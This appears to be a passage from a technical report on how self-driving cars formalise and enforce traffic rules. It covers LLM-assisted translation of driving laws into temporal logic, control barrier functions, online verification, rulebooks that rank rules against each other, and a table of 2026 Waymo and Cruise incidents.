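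Language models could make this work much faster. *TR2MTL* (2024) was an early system for translating traffic rules into metric temporal logic. Saha and colleagues have since tried to translate most of the Virginia driving code that applies to self-driving vehicles. In their method, several models each write a formula for the same law, and software finds sequences of events that one formula permits and another forbids. A model then checks those sequences against the legal text, and the models revise their formulas until the formulas agree.

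The models needed this help because their first attempts to formalise a law all had the same meaning in only 25% of cases, compared with 87% for a set of short robot instructions. The laws average 273 words and often refer to one another.

After revision, human reviewers approved 89 of 106 formulas (84%). For each formula, they looked at one short sequence of events that it forbids and judged whether the law forbids it too. This check can catch a formula that forbids something legal, but not one that permits something illegal. The emergency vehicle formula would pass despite its missing deadline, because a car that never pulls over breaks both the formula and the law. The 84% is therefore an upper limit on the share of correct formulas.

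Zin and colleagues tried a harder kind of text, 20 rules that German courts have derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. Under these rules, a driver may cross the line if it marks the edge of the road, but may not cross it to turn left into a driveway. Properly stowed cargo may stick out over the line in some circumstances. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly when it had to describe the scene first, and 12 when it translated directly from examples. Newer models would probably do better, but the target language had no operators for time, so rules like "stop until the light turns green" tended to become permanent prohibitions.

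### What resists translation

Vague words are the hardest problem, and many of them are vague on purpose. Maierhofer and colleagues explain that traffic laws are imprecise partly because courts have to decide cases with limited evidence. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, complain that the rules rarely have the detail an engineer would expect. A language model can turn "reasonable distance" into a proposition called *safe_distance*, as Zin and colleagues' model often did with such phrases. This is faithful to the law but doesn't specify how many metres the car should leave.

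Each of the 111 German rules has two versions. One detects definite compliance and the other detects definite violation, and anything in between stays undecided. At 20 m/s, for example, a gap under 7 metres might be a definite violation and one over 40 metres definite compliance. This seems the most honest way to handle a vague word. A planner can use the first version to aim for definite compliance, and an investigator can use the second to allege only definite violations.

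Police directions are easy to write into a rule, and the school bus formula covers them with a single word, *officer*. They are hard to detect because the car has to work out whether the person in the road is a police officer, and whether the gesture is meant for it or for the next lane. Maierhofer and colleagues leave police signals, pedestrians, cyclists and buses out of their intersection rules, and they assume that the car has a clear view.

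The law also varies by place. In Germany, a green arrow sign beside a traffic light lets drivers turn right on red after stopping. Some Virginia rules apply only on named roads or in listed counties, and Saha and colleagues' formulas often left out these limits because the models worked from a list of 352 propositions that lacked many places and numerical limits. For the same reason, a law describing several kinds of aggressive driving became a single proposition, *ego_aggressive_driving*, which must never be true.

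A company that moves into a new country can reuse geometric definitions such as "in front of", but it has to review that country's statutes and court decisions, preferably with a local lawyer.

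## How is a prohibition enforced while the vehicle is moving?

Software can enforce a rule at four points between choosing a path and moving the wheels. It can penalise a forbidden manoeuvre, discard every path that contains one, alter an unsafe command, or switch to a simpler backup controller. All four have to act early, because even at 65 km/h a car needs about 40 metres to stop with moderate braking.

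### Four places to enforce a rule

| Method | What the software does | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner cost | Adds a penalty to any path that breaks the rule, then picks the path with the lowest total | Nothing, though a large penalty makes violations rare | Other costs add up to more than the penalty |
| Hard constraint | Discards every path that breaks the rule | The chosen path obeys the rule, if the predictions behind it are right | No path is left |
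| Filter | Changes the planner's command as little as it can to keep the car within the rule | The car stays in states from which it can go on obeying | No command is permitted, or the car responds differently from the filter's model of it |
| Runtime monitor with a backup | Checks the plan or the car's behaviour, and switches to a simpler controller if a check fails | The car falls back on behaviour that engineers have verified | It switches too late, or the backup manoeuvre is itself dangerous |

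Penalties are hard to set. Suppose a car is penalised 60 points for crossing a solid line and one point for each second of delay. It will cross the line to pass a broken-down van if the predicted wait is more than a minute, which is sensible. But it will also cross to get round a slow queue at a junction. Raising the penalty for crossing to 10,000 points would prevent that, but would also keep the car behind the van for nearly three hours.

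A hard constraint can't be traded off against other goals, but the planner may then find no path even when one exists. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, point out that planners that choose from a fixed grid of options can miss a narrow way out. Their own planner uses both costs and constraints. Braking harder than is comfortable is allowed but penalised, while the planned motion can't exceed the car's physical limits or enter space that another road user might occupy.

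Filters and monitors act after the planner, so they can work with a planner that engineers can't inspect. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour, such as following a lane, supplies a planned path and a fail-safe path. One check tests whether the car can physically drive the planned path and whether that path follows traffic rules. Another tests whether the fail-safe path avoids everywhere other road users could be in the worst case. If something fails, the car can take the fail-safe path.

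### Why a prohibition has to act early

A car that brakes at a steady rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Suppose the light ahead is red, the stop line is 40 metres away and the car brakes at 4 m/s²:

At 15 m/s (54 km/h): 15²/(2 × 4) = 28.1 m

At 18 m/s (65 km/h): 18²/(2 × 4) = 40.5 m

The slower car can stop with 12 metres to spare. The faster one can no longer comply, even though it won't reach the line and break the rule for another two seconds. A monitor that only detects cars crossing the line would respond too late to prevent an accident, though its data would be useful for the accident report.

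Without emergency braking, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is 17.9 m/s. This falls to 16.7 m/s if the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, as Pek and Althoff assume for their test car. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² would stop a car travelling at 17.9 m/s in about 20 metres on a dry road, but it might surprise the driver behind. The software therefore needs a rule that limits speed according to the distance to the line and takes effect well before the car reaches it.

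### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how much room the car has left before it can no longer comply. For the stop line, it can be the distance to the line, d, minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2b)

If h is positive, the car can still stop in time. If h is zero, it must brake at the full rate b immediately. If h is negative, it is too late to stop at that rate. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy this condition:

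dh/dt ≥ −α h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant the engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. If the margin starts at zero or more, it therefore never falls below zero, a property called forward invariance.

For the stop line, the condition sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, u. The distance to the line shrinks at speed v, while the stopping distance changes at a rate of v u/b. This gives:

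dh/dt = −v − v u/b

u ≤ −b + α b h/v

With the line 40 metres away, b = 4 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Speed | Margin h | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 27.5 m | Acceleration up to 7 m/s², so in practice no restriction |
| 15 m/s | 11.9 m | Braking at 0.8 m/s² or harder |
| 17 m/s | 3.9 m | Braking at 3.1 m/s² or harder |
| 18 m/s | −0.5 m | The guarantee no longer applies |

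If the planner commands a steady 15 m/s, the filter substitutes gentle braking, the nearest command it permits. With α = 2, the filter would still let the car accelerate at up to 2.3 m/s² at that speed, but would have to brake harder later. The constant α therefore determines how early the filter intervenes.

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) uses these functions to enforce rules such as keeping clear of pedestrians. The controller follows a reference path with as little effort as the rules allow. At each time step it solves a small optimisation problem and holds the resulting command until the next step. The proof of forward invariance requires the condition to hold at every moment, including between steps, so a real system needs short steps or some extra margin.

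The choice of h also matters. If h were only the distance to the line, its rate of change would be −v, which doesn't include acceleration, so the condition wouldn't directly limit braking. Xiao and colleagues handle such cases with a "high order" version of the condition, which differentiates h repeatedly until the acceleration or steering command appears.

### Online verification

Unlike stop lines, other road users move, and the car can't know what they will do next. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, present a method that checks each plan against everything that others could lawfully do. Their goal is "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules.

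The method repeats these steps while the car drives:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The software calculates every area that other road users could occupy at each moment without breaking traffic rules.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car could still escape by braking or swerving.
4. From that point it plans a fail-safe path, which must avoid all those areas and end in a state where the car can remain safe, such as standing still outside a junction.
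5. If the path up to that point and the fail-safe path both pass, the car may follow them. If not, it keeps to the last plan that passed, including its fail-safe ending.

Pek and Althoff prove by induction that this keeps the car safe. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In each later cycle it either adopts a newly verified plan or continues with an old one that already has a verified ending, so it always has a safe plan. In most cycles it doesn't drive the fail-safe path, because a new plan is verified before the car reaches the point where that path begins.

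Pek and Althoff criticise Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, but their own guarantee no longer holds if others break the law. Traffic law does give them a more precise list of what to expect, and their prediction can adjust when a road user misbehaves. They also see an advantage in the developer being able to show, after a collision, that somebody else broke a rule.

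### Tests and computing times

Pek and Althoff report 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series on a fenced test track. The obstacles were a foam car, a foam pedestrian and simulated traffic. For some tests they wrote a deliberately bad planner that weaved from side to side and aimed for random speeds. In one of these tests, the BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards the foam car without reacting to it. After seven seconds the BMW switched to the fail-safe path and stopped just short of the foam car. The BMW remained safe in every experiment.

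*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) describes tests of safety checks on planned manoeuvres. The tests replayed recorded traffic because public roads were too dangerous. The three scenes, all from the Munich area, were a left turn, a lane change and a pedestrian crossing while looking at a phone. In the left turn and pedestrian scenes, Pek compared three planners, one of which ignored all other traffic. The checks kept all three from colliding, but the planner that ignored traffic made the ride rougher, with braking of up to 6 m/s² before the left turn.

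The method normally assumes that pedestrians don't walk out in front of passing cars, because that would be illegal. In the pedestrian scene, the researchers had to remove this assumption for the man with the phone before he stepped off the pavement. Pek suggests that a separate prediction module could decide whether to remove it, but then the man's safety would depend on a module that the proof doesn't cover.

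The computing times were short enough for use in a moving car:

| Test | Time per check |
|---|---|
| Three track experiments | 13, 26 and 23 ms |
| Recorded commuter drive | 36 ms on average |
| Three recorded Munich scenes | 177 ms on average |

The Munich scenes took longer, at 177 milliseconds, because the software also had to map the space the car could reach. That mapping took 92 milliseconds, predicting other road users took 29, and choosing a corridor and planning the path took 56. The car made a new plan every 600 milliseconds, so there was time to spare. But the total doesn't include converting the input data, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.5 metres in 177 milliseconds.

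### Rule checks around learned planners

A learned driving model has no list of rules to which an engineer could add a prohibition, so companies can put a separate check around the model instead. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, justifies such a check in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) by pointing out that even the best AI models sometimes hallucinate, and a car can't undo a mistake and try again.

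Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates paths and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and calls it a "hard backstop". The layer is also based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties, so its checks may lack the kind of proof that comes with a barrier function.

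In its two posts, Waymo doesn't list the laws that the layer checks or explain what the car does after the layer rejects a path. It also doesn't report how often rejections happen, so it is unclear whether the layer corrects the learned model's everyday mistakes or is a last resort that is very rarely needed.

It is also unclear how independent the onboard layer is. In the design Waymo described in 2025, one part of its main AI model produces both the proposed paths and the signals used to validate them. If the layer relies on those signals, one mistake could affect both the path and the check. The car in Austin passed the school bus a month after Waymo published that description. Neither post mentions whether the layer checks the school bus law, or whether it would have relied on the remote agent's wrong answer.

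NVIDIA's DRIVE AV system, which Mercedes-Benz has adopted for its new CLA, runs two sets of software in parallel. An end-to-end AI model does the core driving by turning sensor data directly into driving decisions, and conventional safety software adds guardrails. NVIDIA describes the safety software as a safety-certified system for perception and planning. Separate perception is valuable because it might detect a red light that the AI model missed, whereas a check that relied on the model's own perception would miss it too.

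Mobileye's *Compound AI the framework powering scalable autonomy* describes a system that combines learned models with fixed logic, in which Responsibility-Sensitive Safety supplies safety principles that "don't need to be learned". Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that Mobileye is also developing a slower AI layer to interpret unusual scenes. This layer can't steer or brake, and the planner still computes every path. The layer changes the planner's priorities, for example so that the car avoids overtaking or gives way more readily, which works more like a planner cost than a hard constraint.

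*SanDRA* (2025) adds formal checks to a language model that makes driving decisions. It removes options that would break traffic rules if other vehicles moved in the most likely way, but checks for collisions against a much wider range of movements. If another driver does something unlikely, the car may break a traffic rule, but it should still have a fail-safe path that avoids a crash.

### What the software did not perceive

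If the perception module misses a stop sign, none of these methods can enforce it. The barrier function has no stop line to measure from, and the planner treats the road as open. Pek and Althoff state that their proof requires the car to detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

The software can handle an imprecise detection more easily than a missed one. If the sensors detect a cyclist but can't locate them precisely, the software can enlarge the area it assumes the cyclist might occupy. For places beyond the sensors' range, Pek's software adds imaginary road users at the edge of the car's view, so that the car is ready if a real one appears. But it can't add them everywhere the sensors might have missed something, because then the car would never move.

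Some facts also take longer to establish, so a vehicle may respond later to a police officer's signal to stop than to a red light. Waymo uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to help interpret police hand signals. The company describes such models as too slow for real-time control, so they supply hints to the faster software that drives the car.

### When no command is permitted

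Xiao and colleagues warn that the optimisation problem behind a barrier function can easily have no solution once it includes the limits of the brakes and steering. In the stop line example, a car at 17 m/s has to brake at 3.1 m/s² or harder. If wet leaves limit its braking to 2 m/s², no available command satisfies the filter.

Rules can also conflict. When a pedestrian walks into the lane, the car may be unable to avoid a collision, stay in its lane and keep above the minimum speed all at once. Xiao and colleagues relax the less important rules, but tyre grip still limits how hard the car can brake and steer. A developer therefore has to decide in advance what the car does when the filter finds no solution. Braking as hard as possible is the obvious default, though it may be wrong on a level crossing, where the car could stop on the tracks.

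Online verification avoids this problem by keeping the previous fail-safe path ready, so the car can follow it if no new plan passes. That path is safe only if the assumptions behind it hold, and a driver who runs a red light can block it.

### Braking for nothing

Checks that consider everything others might do will sometimes reject a plan that was safe. To find out how often, Pek and Althoff replayed drives by a human driver along a 17-kilometre commuter route near Munich. On the drive with the most failures, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.6%. They examined each failure by hand:

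| Cause | Failed checks | Was the situation unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| The data on the surroundings were too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| The software lacked right-of-way rules, so it expected others to turn across the car's path | 33 | No |
| The program that calculates fail-safe paths failed | 14 | No |
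| A vehicle ahead left the mapped road to park | 7 | No |

Of the 101 failures, 54 were needless. The software made nearly five checks a second, so one awkward moment could produce several failures. All seven failures in the last row came from a single vehicle. The table can't show how many real dangers the software missed, because the researchers used the software's own definition of safety to decide which of the other 6,056 situations were safe.

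The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car from 49 to 32 km/h. Pek and Althoff expect that passengers wouldn't immediately notice, but the driver behind might. When the car stays in its lane, their method ignores the vehicles following it, because the law requires them to keep a safe distance. But more than a third of the vehicles that Maierhofer and colleagues recorded on German motorways broke the researchers' safe-distance rule. A needless stop could therefore cause a rear-end crash that, under the method's assumptions, would be the following driver's fault.

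Passengers may welcome some extra caution. In a simulator study that Pek describes, 31 people tried adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with and without the safety checks. They felt significantly safer with the checks in four of five scenarios and significantly more comfortable in three. The comparison wasn't quite fair, since only the version with the checks received information about vehicles cutting in.

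More complete rules and maps would remove many of the needless interventions, since missing right-of-way rules alone caused 33 of the 54. Fixing the other causes involves trade-offs. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a gentler fail-safe stop takes longer, so the software has to predict further ahead. The areas that other road users might occupy then grow, and more plans fail. The paper uses fail-safe braking of 4 m/s² as a compromise. A developer could also make the software check whether a danger is real before braking, but Uber's one-second wait in Tempe used up most of the time its car had left.

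## What should the vehicle do when every available path breaks a rule?

Researchers usually answer that the vehicle should break the least important rule it can, and by as little as possible. That requires ranking the rules, and a small change in the ranking can reverse what the vehicle does. In the example below, swapping two rules makes a car cross a solid double line instead of waiting ten minutes.

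*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm for a car that can reach its destination only by breaking rules such as "always travel in right lane". The algorithm finds the route to the destination that violates the rules least.

### How a rulebook compares two paths

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that nuTonomy used in its self-driving cars. A rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score, where an outcome includes the movements of the car and of everyone around it. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. The score for speeding could be the number of seconds spent above the limit. For hitting a person, it could be the kinetic energy transferred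 to the person's body, so a car that can't avoid the collision still slows down as much as possible.

A rulebook is a set of these rules with a priority order. One rule can outrank another, or the two can have equal rank. They can also be incomparable, which means the rulebook does not rank them relative to each other.

Path A is at least as good as path B if, for every rule that A breaks more than B does, A breaks some higher-priority rule less than B does. A is better than B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A.

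If the rules form a single ranked list, the software compares two paths by going down the list until it reaches a rule on which they score differently, then chooses the path with the lower score. This is called lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words in the same way.

The rulebook method has "no concept of infeasibility". A planner with hard constraints can end up with no path, but a rulebook always leaves at least one path that no other path beats, even if every option is terrible.

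### A truck in the lane

Suppose a truck has broken down beside a solid double line and will be there for ten minutes. The car behind it can wait, cross the line by 0.8 metres while the opposite lane is clear, or pass within its lane with 0.2 metres of clearance. The clearance rule requires one metre, which the car gets if it crosses the line.

| Path | Clearance shortfall | Distance over the line | Delay |
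|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 600 s |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0.8 m | 5 s |
| Squeeze past | 0.8 m | 0 | 10 s |

If the rules are ranked clearance first, then line, then progress, the clearance rule eliminates squeezing past. Waiting and crossing the line tie on clearance, so the line rule decides and the car waits. If clearance still comes first but progress ranks above line, the car crosses the line to avoid the delay.

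A rulebook could also put clearance first without ranking the other two rules against each other. Squeezing past would still be the worst path, but the rulebook would not rank the other two paths. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a shared rulebook can settle the important questions and leave the rest to each manufacturer. They prove that adding priorities later never reverses a preference already in the rulebook.

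In a similar test of the planner for nuTonomy's Renault Zoe test car, the car had to get past a stationary vehicle. Getting past had the highest priority, so waiting was never the best option. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary. When the order was reversed, the path stayed in the lane but passed closer to the vehicle than the clearance rule allowed. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) describes a car in a traffic jam that changes lane because arriving on time ranks above staying in lane.

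Under a strict ranking, even a tiny difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on a lower one. If making progress ranked above not crossing a double line, the car would cross the line when waiting took six seconds and crossing took five. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a threshold below which all paths count as equally acceptable under that rule. If the threshold for delay were 30 seconds, the car would wait for a truck that was leaving in 20 seconds but cross the line to pass one that was staying for ten minutes.

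### An oncoming car and an ambulance

Suppose an oncoming car will block the opposite lane for the next ten seconds. If making progress ranks above the rule against crossing the line, the self-driving car should let the oncoming car pass and then cross. If the rule against crossing ranks higher, the self-driving car still waits for the truck to leave.

An ambulance then comes up behind the waiting car. A traffic island beside the car stops it from going round, so the ambulance can't move until the car does. The rulebook now also needs a rule against collisions and one against delaying emergency vehicles.

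| Path | Collision | Clearance shortfall | Ambulance's delay | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the truck to leave | No | 0 | 600 s | 0 |
| Cross now | Head-on | 0 | Not relevant | 0.8 m |
| Let the oncoming car pass, then cross | No | 0 | 15 s | 0.8 m |
| Squeeze past now | No | 0.8 m | 10 s | 0 |

With the rules ranked collision, clearance, ambulance, line, progress, the car lets the oncoming car pass and then crosses. The three original rules are still in the order that made the car wait for the truck, but adding the ambulance rule has changed the result. Censi and colleagues warn that, in general, a new rule is certain to preserve existing preferences only if it ranks below all the others.

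If the ambulance rule ranks above the clearance rule, the car squeezes past the truck to save the ambulance five seconds. Those seconds don't seem worth the risk, because a small steering error could wedge the car against the truck and leave the ambulance stuck. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) also ranks its ambulance rule above keeping a distance from obstacles, but that rule requires the car to move aside and slow down, which is less likely to push it into a tight gap.

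### Relaxing rules until a path exists

A real car has far more than four possible paths, so the planner needs a way to search them. Xiao and colleagues start by enforcing every rule with control barrier functions. If no path obeys them all, the software relaxes the least important group of rules and tries again. With three groups of low, middle and high priority, it relaxes them in this order:

1. None
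2. Low
3. Middle
4. Low and middle
5. High
6. Low and high
7. Middle and high
8. All three

The software also penalises the size of each violation, so it breaks a relaxed rule as little as it can. Each additional group of rules doubles the number of combinations the software may have to try.

Xiao and colleagues tested this in simulation with eight rules. They scored violations from 0 to 1.

| Scene | Rule relaxed | Violation score |
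|---|---|---|
| A moving vehicle, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian | Minimum speed | 0.539 |
| A moving vehicle, two parked vehicles and two pedestrians | Minimum speed | 0.646 |
| A moving vehicle, a parked vehicle and two pedestrians, one of whom has just got out of it | Minimum speed | Not reported |

In the first scene, the car couldn't keep the required distance from both vehicles at normal speed. The required distances shrink as the car slows, so it kept both by driving below the minimum speed.

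In the third scene, the car stopped behind the parked vehicle and stayed there. Minimum speed had the lowest priority, so this was correct under the researchers' ranking. But they wrote that it "might not be a desirable behavior" and also relaxed the rules on lane keeping and comfort. The car then went round the parked vehicle, with a score of 0.058 for leaving its lane.

The same method can judge a path after the fact. A path fails if the software can find a better one, and all three paths that the researchers drew by hand failed. In the third scene, the hand-drawn path came slightly too close to a moving vehicle, a violation scored at 0.01. The software's alternative kept enough distance but broke the minimum speed rule, with a violation score of 0.742. It still ranked higher because a strict ranking puts clearance above minimum speed, regardless of the size of each violation. Xiao and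 colleagues suggest adding a "provisional pass" for paths that fail only narrowly.

### Faster planners

Dealing with the rules one after another takes time. Halder and colleagues grade each violation on a short scale and combine the grades into one large number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. The planner can then consider twelve rules in a single search by choosing the path with the lowest number. The grades are fairly coarse, so two paths that differ slightly on an important rule can get the same grade, and the choice between them then depends on a less important rule.

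On 1,750 simulated scenarios, this method took 0.38 seconds on average. Solving for one rule at a time took 4.9 seconds when it found a path, but it found none in 51.3% of the scenarios. Even 0.38 seconds is too slow for a car that replans at every 0.2-second step, as the simulated car did in a test at a busy junction. There, the car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane, and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in.

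In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) give up the strict ranking to gain speed. Their planner, developed at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, sorts rules into four tiers: safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency. The penalty weights range from 100 million at the top to 1 at the bottom, but a large enough gain in a lower tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one. Only the limits on steering, acceleration and speed are hard constraints, so the planner can relax even collision avoidance.

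In 150 simulated scenarios based on Waymo's recordings, the planner typically took 28 milliseconds to produce a plan. With a time limit on the solver, the slowest plan took 104 milliseconds. Overall, the planner followed the safety and traffic rules about as well as the recorded human drivers, although its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 percentage points lower. It relaxed its collision rule in 2.5% of steps, meaning the car came within the planner's safety distance of something but did not necessarily hit it.

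### When the outcome is uncertain

Wongpiromsarn works through a case in which, unlike the earlier ones, the outcome of each path is uncertain. A car is approaching pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead at 15 m/s. If it slows down, they are more likely to step out, because some will think it is giving way. The probabilities in the example are invented.

| What the car does | Chance that someone steps out | Result if they do |
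|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed and lane | 0.1% | Collision at 15 m/s |
| Slows gently | 1% | Collision at about 13 m/s |
| Brakes hard to a stop | 2% | No collision |
| Keeps its speed but moves 1 metre out of its lane | 0.1% | No collision |

If a 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable, the car should carry on as normal, since that breaks no other rule. If it isn't, the car should move over or brake hard, depending on how far out of its lane it may go. Slowing gently can also be the best choice if the acceptable level of risk is based on how severe a collision would be. The priority order is the same in every case, and only the measure of risk and the acceptable level change.

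A planner also has to find the best path when it can evaluate only some of them. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents an algorithm that can stop at any time and report how far its answer could be from the best one. The tests include a simulated motorway merge.

### Should any rule be absolute?

The main argument for absolute rules is that they are predictable. If a car may never cross a double line, an investigator only has to establish whether it crossed. If it may cross to avoid a long delay, the investigator also has to judge whether the car's estimate of the delay was reasonable.

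Absolute rules also limit the harm from some perception errors. Suppose the software mistakes the last truck in a queue at a red light for a broken-down one. A car that may never cross the centre line is delayed by a minute or two, while one that ranks progress above that rule drives into the opposite lane. A stopped school bus also blocks the lane, so the rule against passing it has to rank well above progress.

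An absolute rule can force a car to do something worse than breaking it. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can avoid it only by crossing a double line into an empty lane. If the rule against crossing is absolute, the car has to hit the obstacle. The designers could write an exception for this case, but Halder and colleagues argue that listing every combination of conflicting rules in advance is often intractable. An absolute rule such as "never hit a pedestrian" also gives no guidance once the car can't obey it.

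Ranked rules can go wrong too. A crash in Romania prompted Wongpiromsarn's pedestrian example. A Tesla steered around a person who had fallen in front of it, entered the opposite lane and hit an oncoming car.

For the most important rules, a strict ranking differs little from an absolute prohibition. In a strict ranking without generous thresholds, saving time can never justify breaking a higher rule, so the car breaks the top rule only when every available path would break it. An absolute rule offers no more protection, because the car can't obey it in that situation either. Weighted penalties don't give the same assurance, which is a good reason to rank safety rules strictly.

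Rules in the middle, such as the ban on crossing a double line, are harder cases. An absolute ban seems reasonable when waiting only causes a delay and a person can approve an exception, but it is much harder to defend when an ambulance is behind the car.

Ranked rules can be audited if the company keeps good records. The Torc planner logs how far it relaxed each rule in every cycle, so an engineer can use the log to find out which rule the planner relaxed, but not whether the ranking was right.

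### Who chooses the order?

nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and regard every other priority as open to discussion. Even with safety fixed, the other 11 groups can be ranked in almost 40 million ways.

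They argue that engineers shouldn't choose the priorities for safety and liability, which belong in national and global regulations after public debate. One of their experiments shows why. They gave the planner false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, making a collision unavoidable. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding blame came first, it stayed in its lane, where it would hit a vehicle driving the wrong way at a higher speed. A company has an obvious financial interest in putting blame first, while the people in both vehicles may prefer the slower collision.

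Designers who rank progress above a traffic law are also deciding in advance that a whole fleet will break that law. A human driver who crosses a double line makes that decision once, on the spot. If the law already lets drivers pass a stationary vehicle, the designers can write that exception into the vehicle's rule. Otherwise, the company needs a better justification than its passengers' convenience.

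Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could supply a basic rulebook, to which designers would add thresholds and measures of risk. But in the pedestrian example, those additions determined whether the car braked, moved over or carried on. A regulator that set only the order of the rules would leave much of the decision to the company.

There is little evidence on which rankings of rules the public would accept. Wongpiromsarn cites an earlier study that used preference data to show that people disagree about the best way to drive. That disagreement makes it hard to justify any ranking as what people want, and it doesn't help a regulator choose one. The best ranking may also depend on the situation. For this reason, *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios with ranked rules, treats its rankings only as a baseline and proposes adjusting them with data.

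Data on how people drive would be easier to collect, but the car would learn their bad habits too. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a motorway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. A ranking learned from those drivers would put keeping up with traffic above the speed limit. Driving at 65 among them could also be dangerous, so the regulator would still have to decide which rule comes first.

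## Which traffic situations defeat fixed rules and automatic stops?

Driverless cars have repeatedly failed to handle temporary road closures and people directing traffic, because the usual signs, markings and maps no longer show what a driver may do. Automatic stops can also fail if the car stops somewhere dangerous or causes harm on the way there. In 2026 Waymo's cars had trouble with closed lanes, police officers and a railway crossing, and in November California barred them from its freeways.

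These situations make up a small part of driving. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. But that figure doesn't count cases where a car drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone.

### What failed in each case

Some incidents start because the software misses or misreads something, such as a ramp-closure sign. In others, the software has the facts right but takes the wrong action because its rule lacks an exception or gives another danger too much weight. The automatic response can also cause harm. Several incidents combine these failures, and public evidence often doesn't establish the cause.

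| Incident | What seems to have failed | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, April 2026: Waymo cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps | The software did not recognise the closures | Why it missed the signs |
| San Francisco Bay Area, May 2026: Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes | Recognition, the ranking of hazards, or both | Which cause applied to which car |
| US 101, 5 November 2026: three Waymo cars entered a closure | Unclear | Whether the cause was the same as in May |
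| Interstate 280, 6 November 2026: a Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing the traffic | Recognition or a missing rule | How the software classified the patrol cars |
| Intersection directed by an officer: a Waymo car was in a collision | The car did not keep to the officer's instruction after losing sight of the officer | Which rule should have held it there |
| Flooded roads: Waymo cars could slow without stopping | The rule for responding to detected water | Whether the software also misjudged the depth |
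| San Francisco, October 2023: a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian | The software misread an impact, and its automatic response then did harm | Little about the basic sequence |
| San Diego, November 2026: a Waymo car stopped on railway tracks | The car stopped in a dangerous place | Why it stopped there |

The flooded roads seem to be the clearest case of a bad rule. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping. The software needed a rule that required a stop, so detecting the water sooner would not have been enough alone.

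### Closed freeway lanes in spring

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times in April and May 2026. Waymo reported the defect to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

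In an account from the same week, passenger Elliot Slade wrote that a Waymo car "blasted through cones", sped up to highway speed among construction trucks and had police chasing it (SFist, 2026). The date suggests that this was one of the seven cars, but the recall report doesn't identify individual trips.

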